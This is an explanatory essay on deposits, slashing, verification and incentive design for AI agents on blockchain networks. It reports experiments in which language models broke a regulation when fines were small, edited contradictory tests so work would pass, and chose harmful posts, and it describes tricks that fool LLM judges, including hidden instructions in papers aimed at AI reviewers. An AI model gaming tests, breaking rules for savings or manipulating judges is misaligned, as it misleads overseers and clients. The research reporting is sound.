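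Mistaken penalties quickly make deposits impractical:

| Honest work wrongly punished | Minimum stake | Honest agent's average loss per job |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | $0 |
| 1% | $52,600 | $526 |
| 5% | $66,700 | $3,330 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 15% | $200,000 | $30,000 |

If the network punished 20% of honest work, honest and dishonest agents would face the same risk, and no deposit would deter cheating. Better checking helps far more than a larger deposit. If the network caught half of all cheats and still punished 1% of honest work, a deposit of $20,400 would be enough, and an honest agent's average loss would fall to $204.

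An honest operator loses an average of $526 per job, but she usually loses nothing and occasionally loses $52,600. A loss that large could bankrupt a small business even if its fees cover the average.

### One deposit behind many jobs

The formula treats each job separately, but an agent may use one deposit for thousands of jobs. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies this problem in services that run language models for customers. A provider can cheat by running a cheaper model than the one it promised. Systems such as EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn require a deposit, rerun some of the queries and slash the provider if the results don't match.

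These systems take only part of the deposit for each offence. Suppose a provider saves $1 per query by substituting a cheaper model, the system checks 1% of queries, and each detected cheat costs 20% of the deposit. With a $500 deposit, the expected penalty is $1 per query, so the provider gains nothing from cheating. But after the first penalty the deposit is only $400 and the expected penalty falls to 80 cents, so the provider gains an average of 20 cents each time it cheats.

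The gap grows the longer the provider expects to stay. In the model of Shang and colleagues, deterring a provider that always cheats takes about 4% more stake if the provider has a 5% chance of leaving each round, and about 20% more if that chance is 1%. They estimate that providers on the three systems could earn 1.5% to 8.2% more by cheating. These estimates assume a 5% chance of leaving each day, but the paper reports actual exit rates of 0.5% to 1.5%, which would make the problem worse.

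Taking the whole deposit after the first offence would close the gap, but a single mistaken finding would then cost an honest provider its whole deposit. Shang and colleagues instead suggest checking suspicious providers more often, raising the penalty rate for those with a bad record, and keeping deposits at risk for some time after a withdrawal request. In a deliberately difficult simulation, these measures reduced the profits from the strongest forms of cheating by 31% to 54%. The simulated cheats followed programmed strategies, so the results don't show how language models would respond.

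A deposit can also back several services at once. Through EigenLayer, for example, Ethereum validators can pledge ether they have already staked, a practice called restaking. If an operator pledges the same $50,000 to three services and cheats all of them, the services can't each take $50,000. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) distinguishes this double counting from the risk that one fault causes slashing on all the services. Giving each service its own deposit avoids double counting but doesn't protect an investor from a shared fault.

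### Why agents are harder to punish than validators

A slashing contract can easily detect that an agent missed a deadline or paid an address it had promised not to pay, but it can't tell from the ledger alone whether the agent's research was careless. Someone has to judge the work, and mistakes in that judgement raise q and lower p.

An agent may also cause more harm than its deposit can cover. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. People who can't pay for all the damage they might cause have too little reason to be careful, because the law can't take more than they own.

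Suppose an agent manages other people's money and has a 1% chance of losing $1 million of it. Extra testing would prevent this and cost the operator $2,000. The testing is worthwhile, since it prevents an average loss of $10,000. But if the operator risks only a $50,000 deposit, her expected loss is $500, so she saves money by skipping the test. The deposit would have to be at least $200,000 to change her mind. Compulsory insurance might cover the rest of the harm, but the insurer would then need a way to make her careful.

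An attacker can also profit outside the protocol. Suppose an AI validator has staked $5,000 and judges a dispute over a $500 report. If someone has bet $100,000 elsewhere on the outcome, he can offer the validator's operator a bribe larger than her deposit. Budish and colleagues cite Deb and others, who argue that targeted slashing makes small bribes ineffective. Slashing can't stop a large enough bribe, and the network has no way to measure how much anyone stands to gain outside it.

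Forfeiting deposits can also punish honest mistakes. *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of language models, uses a panel of humans, computer programs and other language models. An auditor who votes wrongly may lose some stake, and the risk is higher for auditors with a poor record. If a correct vote earns $1 and a wrong vote has a 50% chance of costing $20, an honest auditor who is wrong 10% of the time loses an average of ten cents per vote and would do better to leave.

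*TRUST* analyses these incentives only for humans because it assumes that language models' votes are verifiable and therefore always correct. Slashing would be easy to design if that were true, but a model that makes occasional mistakes would face the same losses as the human auditor, and its operator would have the same reason to withdraw it.

Under Ethereum's formula, operators would lose a larger share of their deposits when many agents make the same error. Suppose 100 operators stake $52,600 each, and 40 of them use the same model. If one forged invoice fools all 40, they lose their entire deposits, about $2.1 million in total. An operator who made the same mistake alone would lose only 3% of its deposit. This gives operators a reason to choose an uncommon model, but they may not know which models make the same mistakes.

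*Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) considers a related rule for providers hired to deliver mathematical proofs, under which the network can slash all of them when an attack succeeds, even those that did their work. The paper acknowledges that this may discourage providers from posting a deposit, but argues that the rule is practical if the stakes are small enough. The network could also designate several providers and slash only if all of them fail. In the paper's examples, deposits reduced the network's worst-case loss by 4.5% to 47.5%.

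### Who responds to the loss?

A penalty can influence an agent's operator whether or not the model understands it. After losing a deposit, the operator can choose a better model, tighten its spending limits or shut the agent down. The penalty works this way only if the operator bears the loss. If a hosted service stakes its customers' money, the customers lose their deposits, but the company decides how the agents work.

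A forfeitable deposit affects a model's behavior only if the model responds to what it is told or observes about penalties, or if someone uses the forfeitures to train it. An agent that starts each task without information about earlier penalties may repeat the same mistake until the deposit is gone.

In their survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen and colleagues write that AI agents respond less than humans to financial, legal and reputational concerns and are worse at following unwritten rules. An AI lawyer may need special training to know that invented citations can ruin an argument, whereas a human lawyer doesn't. They therefore recommend making undesirable behaviour explicitly costly, and suggest that cryptoeconomic protocols could suit agents because the protocols' rules are exact.

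These claims support written rules more strongly than slashing. An exact rule helps an agent that wouldn't otherwise know what is forbidden. But if agents respond weakly to money, they should also respond weakly to losing a deposit. Allen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recommending such protocols for systems whose agents are "designed to be rational". They don't measure how weakly agents respond to financial penalties, but several recent experiments have begun to.

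### Experiments with fines and audits

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports the most direct test. In it, 12 language models had to recommend office suppliers for a simulated company. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so obeying the rule cost $2,400 more.

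When the prompt included the requirement but no fine, 11 models complied in at least 96% of trials. The researchers then added a $2,400 fine and said that an audit was unlikely. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, both Google models, but didn't change for five others. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which daycare centres started fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. The models may have had a simpler reason to break the rule, since their instructions were to save money and risking an unlikely $2,400 fine was cheaper on average than paying $2,400 for certain. The models that changed their recommendations acted for their employer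 roughly as the deterrence formula predicts.

A deposit that is too small could therefore be worse than a plain prohibition. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the prompt for models like Gemini 3 Flash. This would be hard on a public blockchain, where an agent can look up the penalty in the slashing contract.

Other information sometimes affected compliance more than the fine did. When the regulation was worded less strictly and the fine was small, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of trials. This rose to 92% when it was also told that another company had been fined. Under the same wording and fine, an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. The experiment ran only 25 trials for each combination, so small differences between models aren't reliable. No model or company lost real money.

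Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested the threat of an audit with no fine attached. Five models had to write short programs that met a specification and passed a set of tests. One test contradicted the specification, so a model could pass every test only by breaking the specification or changing the tests. In half of the 600 attempts, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every change.

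The warning seemed to reduce cheating overall, but the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of attempts without the warning and 75% with it. The warning had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Two Claude models did not cheat in either condition. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the warning and 26 of 60 with it.

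A clearer instruction worked much better. The researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the model should leave the contradictory test failing and report it. With this sentence, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. The original instructions said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, so some of the cheating probably came from conflicting instructions. For an owner with the same problem, rewriting the instructions would be cheaper than requiring a deposit.

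Losing points didn't seem to deter harmful posts in *MemeEconomy* (2026), in which agents chose content to post and competed for karma. Agents picked harmful content 63.3% of the time after the platform had removed one of their posts, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. This doesn't prove that removals made agents behave worse, because those that often chose harmful posts were also more likely to have one removed. Nine of the ten agents in a tournament made harmful choices even though they would have earned more karma without them, which is stronger evidence that the rewards weren't guiding their behaviour.

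*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared language models with people in a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. In one version, players could punish each other by reducing the other's earnings. This option raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, while the language models' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The players chose whom to punish, so the result is weaker evidence about penalties that follow automatically from a known offence.

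In these experiments, some models respond strongly to the size of a fine or the chance of an audit, while others hardly respond at all. An operator who changes models could therefore lose any deterrent effect the deposit had on the old one.

### Penalties that change the model or remove it

Training can make a model respond to penalties that it would otherwise ignore. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues occasionally checked these scores against a more reliable measure and penalized answers whose original scores were much too high.

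One experiment kept the average fine constant while changing how often answers were checked. One version checked 2% of answers with a fine rate of 50, and another checked 20% with a rate of 5. Under the deterrence formula, both should be equally effective. But independent judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2% of the time when 2% were checked and 71.4% when 20% were checked, compared with 66.6% when none were.

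Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training updates, which a few answers can dominate when fines are rare and very large. Frequent small fines give a steadier signal. More frequent checks also produced more accurate scores, but a version with checks and no fines suggested that this explained only a small part of the improvement. They tested the fines on one small model with 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

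This complicates slashing, because networks usually rely on rare, severe penalties. Few agents would learn from those penalties anyway. An operator who rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can change its prompt after losing a deposit, but the model isn't automatically trained on what happened.

A deposit can still protect a network from an agent that doesn't learn from losing it. *BE-CTDE* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents learn together and each puts up a stake in every round. An agent that the system flags as dishonest loses its stake. The others get theirs back with a reward and a share of the confiscated money. Agents can't add funds, so one whose balance falls below a minimum permanently loses its influence on the training.

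Suppose each stake is ten tokens and an agent can gain at most one token in a round without being flagged. If the system flags the agent in more than one round in 11 (about 9.1%), its balance falls on average and it will eventually be excluded, even if the losses never change its behaviour. But an honest agent that triggers false alarms 10% of the time will be excluded too. Outside a closed system, an operator could also refill the wallet or register a new agent.

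### Proposed deposits for AI agents

*AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (Borjigin, Zhou and He, 2025) proposes deposits for agents that verify, value and sell digital shares in property. It builds on Chaffer's proposed AgentBound Tokens, which are permanently tied to one agent and can be confiscated by a contract for misconduct. Another AI agent supervises the system and can trigger confiscation, so an attacker who manipulated this supervisor might be able to have honest agents' deposits confiscated. The paper illustrates the design with a case study of property sales, which doesn't test whether agents behave better when they have something at stake.

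*AgentCity* (2026) goes further in setting the size of deposits, basing it on how likely the network is to detect an offence and how likely agents are to collude. For checks in which several agents do the same work and compare the results, it uses a detection rate of 50%, the midpoint of a range and not a measured result. If three agents do the work and two votes decide the outcome, two colluding agents can approve bad work even if the third notices it. Under the default rules, an agent loses 100 units if it fails after committing to a task and its full deposit if its fault forces the whole mission to stop.

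*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that agents can't be fined "in any meaningful way" and often have no assets to use as collateral. It suggests that they stake their reputation instead, so that a default would damage their record and reduce their future opportunities. An agent could then start without a large deposit, but the scheme depends on reputations being hard to replace. On ERC-8004, ratings cost little to produce and an operator can abandon a bad identity.

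No published trial seems to have backed language-model agents with real deposits and measured whether the agents or their operators behaved better. Shang and colleagues' study of inference services comes closest, but its results are from calculations and simulations. A useful trial would give the same paid jobs to agents with and without deposits, and vary whether the model is told about the deposit and whether the operator or the customer loses the money. It would also need to record any changes operators made to their agents, because improvements due to more careful operators could otherwise be attributed to the model.

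## Checking that an agent did the work it was paid for

Before a network can confiscate an agent's deposit for bad work, someone has to check the work. On an open network, the checker is also paid, and may save money by skipping the check or earn more by lying about the result.

### A $500 job in escrow

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, drafted an Ethereum standard for holding an agent's payment until its work has passed a check. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether the work is acceptable. An order for a $500 market report would go through four stages:

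1. **Open.** The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and the evaluator's address, and agrees on a price with the provider.
2. **Funded.** The client moves $500 into the smart contract and can't withdraw it before the deadline.
3. **Submitted.** The provider sends the contract a short reference to the report, such as a hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file). The report itself can stay off the blockchain.
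4. **Closed.** If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the provider. If the evaluator rejects the work, or does nothing until the deadline, the client can get the money back.

The evaluator's decision cannot be appealed. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator "can complete or reject arbitrarily" and suggest relying on reputation or stake for valuable jobs.

This gives both the provider and the client a reason to corrupt the evaluator. A provider with a worthless report profits from paying any bribe below $500 to get it approved. A client who has already read a good report profits from having it rejected, and she only needs the evaluator to stay silent. If the evaluator earns a 2% fee, or $10, a $50 bribe equals the fees from five honest jobs. The client may also name herself as evaluator, which lets her keep the report and take her money back. Mao and colleagues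 add that a provider can create fake evaluator identities.

In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on an Ethereum forum, one contributor proposed that evaluators post a deposit and that the network assign them at random, so the client can't choose a friend. But the provider could still approach the chosen evaluator, whose address is in the public job record.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, ran the escrow code on jobs with one correct answer, the hash of a document. They scripted the evaluator's misbehaviour, so their results show what the contract permits, not how often evaluators misbehave. When the evaluator could decide freely, the contract paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. Making approval depend on a program that recalculated the hash stopped payment for the 12 wrong submissions, but the contract still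 paid for only 8 of the 16 correct ones. It paid for all 16 once the provider could start the check without waiting for the evaluator.

A program can therefore replace the evaluator when it can calculate the right answer. Most work that people want from a language model doesn't have an answer that a program can calculate, so researchers have looked for other things to check.

### Running the job again

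One way to check the work is to run the same model on the same input again and compare the results. A match shows that the provider used the promised model, as long as the people repeating the work are honest. Each repetition costs about as much as the original, so checking one job in 100 adds about 1% to the total cost.

Two honest runs may not match, however. A language model picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, but the parties can make these choices repeatable by agreeing on a random seed, the number that determines them. Rounding is harder to control. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics chips vary the order. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ.

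*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that requires the output of a repeated computation to match the original exactly. Small random audits carry no penalty. A formal challenge goes to a committee, and the provider can lose its deposit if at least two-thirds of the committee's votes are for a mismatch. Allen and colleagues describe two systems for handling rounding differences. Verde fixes the order of the additions so that different chips agree to the last digit. TAO accepts small differences, with a separate limit for each type of operation.

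Many agents can't be checked by rerunning them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that repeating a run takes the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the full prompt and the seed, and that customers of a closed model never have all three. A client therefore can't rerun an agent built on Claude or GPT. Even with an open model, the checker would need a copy of every web page the agent read, because the pages may have changed.

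A challenge period reduces how many times the work is repeated. The provider posts a result and a deposit, and the contract accepts the result unless someone objects within, say, a week. If someone objects, both sides submit the state of their calculation at the halfway point. If the two states match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Forty rounds of halving reduce a trillion steps to one, and the contract can run only that step to determine who was wrong.

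Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that process transactions for Ethereum, settle disputes this way. Allen and colleagues write that the method has not worked for AI models, because keeping a provable record of every change to memory slows such large calculations too much. Newer designs divide the work into bigger pieces, but they still need the two sides' calculations to match, or a rule for how far they may differ.

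When nobody disputes a job, verification adds a delay but little expense. Somebody still has to repeat jobs to find the bad ones, though. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) explicitly assumes that for every wrong result, at least one participant can detect and demonstrate the error at finite cost. That assumption may not hold if, for example, an agent invents an interview for a market report.

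### Cryptographic proofs and sealed chips

A provider can instead attach a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output. Before taking jobs, the provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The client can check the proof without rerunning the model, and a forged proof has a negligible chance of passing. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing beyond the claim, so it can keep the weights secret.

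These proofs are expensive, although the cost is falling. In measurements published in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an older system called zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a multiple of 41 to 50 and a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which is more than the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents. At the same rate, proofs would add about $31 to a $500 report that took two million tokens to write, which a client might well accept. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit only models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the prompt. The three baselines differ, so these multiples can't be used to rank the systems.

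Sable avoids rounding differences by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic and generates its random choices from a fixed seed, so the same input always gives the same output. The converted model behaves somewhat differently from the original. In one test, its most likely next token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions. On two other models, the conversion changed scores on standard knowledge and arithmetic tests by less than two percentage points. The provider has to serve the converted model to customers, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

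Song's own design does not change the original model. It checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation and allows for rounding. At its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. These settings are strict enough to catch a provider who routes whole requests to a cheaper model, but far too loose for an evaluator's verdict, where one changed token can turn "reject" into "approve".

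Statistical checks take even less computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its record of a run, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. The checker follows a random path through the recorded calculation and tests each step along it. Allen and colleagues explain that this test catches a provider who ran a different model but may not catch one who fabricates the record.

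Trusted hardware relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of mathematics. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that runs a program and signs a statement identifying that program. In a 2024 study of Nvidia's H100 chip, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that running language models this way slowed typical queries by less than 7%, though some of the researchers worked for Phala, a company that sells such services. The method works even when output varies between runs, because the signature covers one particular run and nobody has to reproduce it.

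The weakness of trusted hardware is physical access. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the signing keys of Intel and AMD processors. Anyone with such a key can sign false proof that a program ran. The party being checked often keeps the server in its own building, so the client also has to trust whoever guards the machine. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines trusted hardware with a challenge period, which helps only if someone is ready to challenge a false result.

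### A correct run of the wrong program

Like the ledger, these methods show only that a program ran correctly, not whether the client got a report she could use to choose a supplier.

If the model invents a sales figure, a valid proof confirms only that the model wrote that figure. If a web page it read contained a hidden instruction to praise a particular supplier, the proof confirms only that the model processed the page correctly, including the instruction. The provider usually writes the prompt too, so he could ask for "two thousand words that look like market research" and still prove that the promised model answered.

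Sun and colleagues point out that a proof of execution shows that the provider did the task only if the proved statement includes the condition for accepting the work. That condition is easy to write for sorting a list, since the output must contain the same items in the right order. Nobody has written one for a good market report, so someone has to read the report to judge it. The proof still stops the provider from charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one.

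### Language models as judges

A language model can check a report for a few cents, which makes it the obvious evaluator for small jobs. But its verdict doesn't prove that the agent did the work, and a second run may give a different verdict.

Sun and colleagues tested 14 models on answers to 120 requests. Human raters had scored the answers for helpfulness, and by those scores 48 were good enough to pay for and 72 were not. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, approved 57 of the 72 poor answers. The 9-billion-parameter version approved only 19 of them, but it also failed to approve 19 good answers. The larger Qwen3.6 Plus approved 16 poor answers and failed to approve 25 good ones, so relying on it would have left more than half of the providers who gave good answers unpaid. Helpfulness scores only roughly indicate whether an answer fulfills a contract, and the choice between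 a 2 and a 3 is subjective, so some of these errors are only disagreements with the raters.

GLM-5.3 failed to give a usable verdict in 39 cases, nearly always because it reached its token limit first. Under ERC-8183, the client gets her money back if there is no verdict by the deadline, however good the work was.

Adding a second judge barely reduced wrong approvals. When Sun and colleagues required both the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 E4B to approve, 17 of Qwen's 19 wrong approvals still went through. Gemma voted against none of the 19, and the other two were blocked only because it gave no usable answer. Adding a third, more lenient model and deciding by majority doubled the wrong approvals to 34.

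Nobody had written those answers to fool a judge, but a provider with $500 at stake might try to. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2024) answered every question with the same irrelevant reply. They laid out the reply to interfere with the judge's instructions, then refined it by automated trial and error. It achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares two answers.

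Much simpler tricks can work too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) gave LLM judges a question, the correct answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. Several judges, including GPT-4o, often accepted a candidate that was just a single colon or the words "Thought process:". Training a judge on examples of such empty answers nearly eliminated the problem, at least for tricks of this kind.

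People already try to trick real AI judges. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text on a white background, telling AI reviewers to be positive. Newer models probably resist the tricks from 2024 and 2025, but a provider can look for new ones. If he knows which model will judge the report and how it is prompted, he can test drafts on his own copy of the judge. Suppose each bad draft has a 1% chance of passing, and writing and testing one costs five cents. He needs 100 drafts on average, so he spends about $5 to get the $500 payment.

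### Why checkers stop checking

A better judge helps only if somebody pays for it to check the work. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Loi Luu and colleagues, 2015) described a similar problem for Ethereum's miners, who were supposed to check the transactions in each other's blocks. Checking took computing time that they could have spent competing for the next block, a conflict the paper called the verifier's dilemma.

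Suppose a check costs $1 and catching a cheat pays $100. If 3% of jobs are dishonest, a check earns $3 on average, so people check. Cheating then becomes riskier and declines. Once fewer than 1% of jobs are dishonest, a check earns less than it costs, so people stop checking and cheating rises again. The share of dishonest jobs therefore settles around 1% rather than falling to zero.

Larger penalties don't change that figure by themselves. If a provider gains $50 by faking a report and loses $450 when caught, cheating stops paying once people check more than 10% of jobs. If the loss is $950, checking 5% is enough. But the checkers' costs and rewards haven't changed, so they still stop checking when the share of dishonest jobs falls to 1%. The higher penalty therefore leads to less checking instead of less cheating, unless some of it goes to the person who caught the cheat. Adding checkers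 can even increase cheating. If ten of them find the same error and split the $100 reward, a check pays only when more than 10% of jobs are dishonest.

In ERC-8183's reference code, the contract pays the evaluator's fee only if the evaluator approves the work. In the example above, an evaluator earns $10 a job by approving every report unread, but nothing for reading a bad report and rejecting it.

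One remedy is to plant errors, which Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed in 2017 for a system called Truebit. The system occasionally orders a provider to submit a wrong answer and pays a jackpot to whoever finds it. With a planted error in 2% of jobs and a $100 jackpot, a check that costs $1 earns $2 on average, even if every provider is honest. The jackpots cost the network up to $2 per job, which is trivial for a $500 report but 40 times the price of a five-cent lookup.

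The provider knows which errors are planted, so he can tell an accomplice and share the jackpot. One person might also claim the jackpot under several names, which Truebit discourages by shrinking the payout as more challengers appear. With AI agents, a planted error has to be undeniable, such as a changed revenue figure, so checkers learn to look for changed figures and would pass a report that leaves out the client's most important competitor.

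### Paying voters to agree

When a network can't determine who is right, it can have several people vote and reward those in the majority. The hope is that each voter will tell the truth because they expect the others to. In an example from *VeriLLM* (2025), verifiers checking a model's output receive 6 units if they agree with the accepted group and lose 2 if they disagree.

The rule also pays voters who don't check the work. If 99% of jobs are done honestly, a voter who always approves will nearly always be in the majority.

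A briber can do more damage. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, described how in a 2015 blog post, *The P + epsilon Attack*. Suppose voters in the majority earn $6 and the rest earn nothing. The briber promises $6.10 to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. A voter then faces these payoffs:

| The voter chooses | The true answer wins | The false answer wins |
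|---|---|---|
| The true answer | $6.00 | $0 |
| The false answer | $6.10 from the briber | $6.00 from the network |

Voting for the false answer never pays less and usually pays more, whatever the other voters do. If all the voters work this out, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. He still needs enough money to make his promise believable, which he can lock in a smart contract. With 21 voters, at most ten can be on the losing side, so he needs $61 to try for a $500 payment. Under VeriLLM's example rule, he would have to promise a little over 8 units, because the bribe must also cover the penalty.

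The attack fails if enough voters care about the truth or don't trust the briber, and then it costs him money. Some networks also let the loser of a dispute appeal to a larger jury, which raises the sum the briber has to lock up. But if the larger jury earns its reward the same way, he can make it the same offer.

Sun and colleagues calculate what bribery would cost if voters risked a penalty for a false vote even when their side won. If each false vote had a 20% chance of costing the voter $1,000, buying 11 votes would cost at least $2,200 on average. Imposing the penalty requires evidence of the truth from outside the vote, which they warn may not exist for subjective work.

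A vote of this kind went wrong in March 2025 on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Polymarket settles disputed questions through UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on the answer, with those in the minority losing tokens to those in the majority. They voted "yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April. According to press reports, one holder had cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket said the result contradicted its clarification of the question, but it refused to refund the losers.

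Nobody has shown that a bribe was involved, and some voters may have read the question differently. A quarter of the votes isn't enough to win alone, but when a large holder's preference becomes known, the other voters have a financial reason to vote for the side they expect to win.

### Voters that read the same sources

Using AI agents as voters would make such votes cheaper to run, but it would weaken the reason to expect truthful answers. People have to guess what others will say, and the truth is a natural guess. An agent can instead use its own model's answer to predict the other votes, because many of the other voters probably run the same model. If a well-written summary is usually enough to get that model to approve a report, "approve" is the safe vote even if the report is inaccurate.

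The rule can punish the one agent that does its job. Suppose seven agents vote under VeriLLM's rule, treating its units as dollars, and six of them approve after reading only the provider's summary. The seventh spends $1 looking up the original figures and finds that the provider made them up. If it votes to reject, it loses $3, including the $1 it spent. If it had approved without looking, it would have earned $6. An operator who watches her agent's earnings would tell it to stop checking the figures.

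Sun and colleagues use a standard formula to show how little extra voters add when errors are shared. It gives the number of independent voters that n correlated ones are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two voters' errors. If ρ is 0.5, seven voters are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

AI agents might be easier or harder to bribe than people. Some models might refuse bribes of any size. But an operator could run an agent in trusted hardware and prove in advance how it will vote, so a briber could be more confident of getting the votes they pay for. No published experiment seems to have tested Buterin's offer on language models voting for real money.

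An attacker may not need bribes if the agents all consult the same website. Sun and colleagues show that the cheapest attack never costs more than causing a shared mistake, however large the voters' deposits are. If it costs $200 to plant a false press release where all seven agents will find it, the attacker can win the vote for $200, even if each agent has staked $1 million.

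## Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

A network can pay only for what somebody can measure. If the measure leaves out part of what the designers wanted, participants may earn the most by following every rule without delivering that part. Such a protocol is incentive-compatible, because nobody gains by breaking the rules, but it doesn't achieve its purpose. VeriLLM's voting rule has this flaw on a small scale, because it pays for agreement rather than checking.

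### Strong pay for one of two tasks

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the problem in 1991 with a model of a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Effort on one task makes the others harder to do, so a higher reward for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even for work it could measure perfectly. For example, teachers paid by test results may teach less of what the tests leave out.

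Suppose a network pays an agent's operator for each research request the agent completes. In an hour, the agent can answer 60 requests without checking its sources, or 20 if it checks them. Careful answers also bring customers back, which is worth $3 an hour to the operator.

| Reward per request | Hourly earnings with checks | Hourly earnings without checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $1 + $3 = $4 | $3 |
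| 10 cents | $2 + $3 = $5 | $6 |

The operator keeps the checks when the reward is five cents, but drops them if the network doubles it to get more work done. She switches at 7.5 cents, and a fine for breaking the rules wouldn't prevent this, because she hasn't broken any.

A fixed fee is a less useful remedy here than in a school. Holmström and Milgrom assumed that employees will do some work without extra pay, but an operator has to pay for every call to the model. A fixed fee would therefore give her a reason to run the agent as little as possible. An owner who runs her own agent avoids this problem because she benefits from the work.

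### Reward hacking with a public rule

Reward hacking in machine learning is a similar failure. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race.

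OpenAI could stop the training and change the reward, losing only some computing time. A network's reward rule is public and pays out money, so people have a reason to look for flaws in it, and anyone can copy a trick that works. An agent told only to maximise its earnings may find such a trick by itself. People who use the trick keep what they have already earned and have a reason to oppose any correction. If the network divides a fixed sum by score, honest participants also lose income, because fake work that doubles the total score halves their pay.

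### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor is a network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) describes the network's 128 subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. In each subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. These roles are different from those of Bitcoin's miners and the validators that keep a ledger. Miners get 41% of the subnet's new tokens, validators and the people who stake with them get 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%.

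Roughly every 72 minutes, a program called Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores. Suppose validators A, B and C hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, and think that a miner deserves 10%, 12% and 30% of the miners' rewards. The program finds the stake-weighted median, here 12%, and cuts C's score down to it. The miner's combined score is:

0.40 × 10% + 0.35 × 12% + 0.25 × 12% = 11.2%

C therefore can't do much for a friend whose work the others rate poorly. The network pays each validator according to its stake and how closely its scores match the combined result. This rewards validators for agreeing with each other, and the network doesn't check whether they looked at the work.

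### Copying the other validators

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation behind Bittensor's early development, proves under simplifying assumptions that a validator earns the most in a round by submitting exactly the consensus score for each miner. An honest validator doesn't know that score in advance. But validators' scores were public, so a copier could submit the median of the latest ones.

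According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, validators who copied others' scores earned more per staked token than any honest validator, because each honest one disagreed slightly with the rest. Copiers also saved the cost of evaluating miners. If everyone copied, the scores would no longer contain any information about the miners' work.

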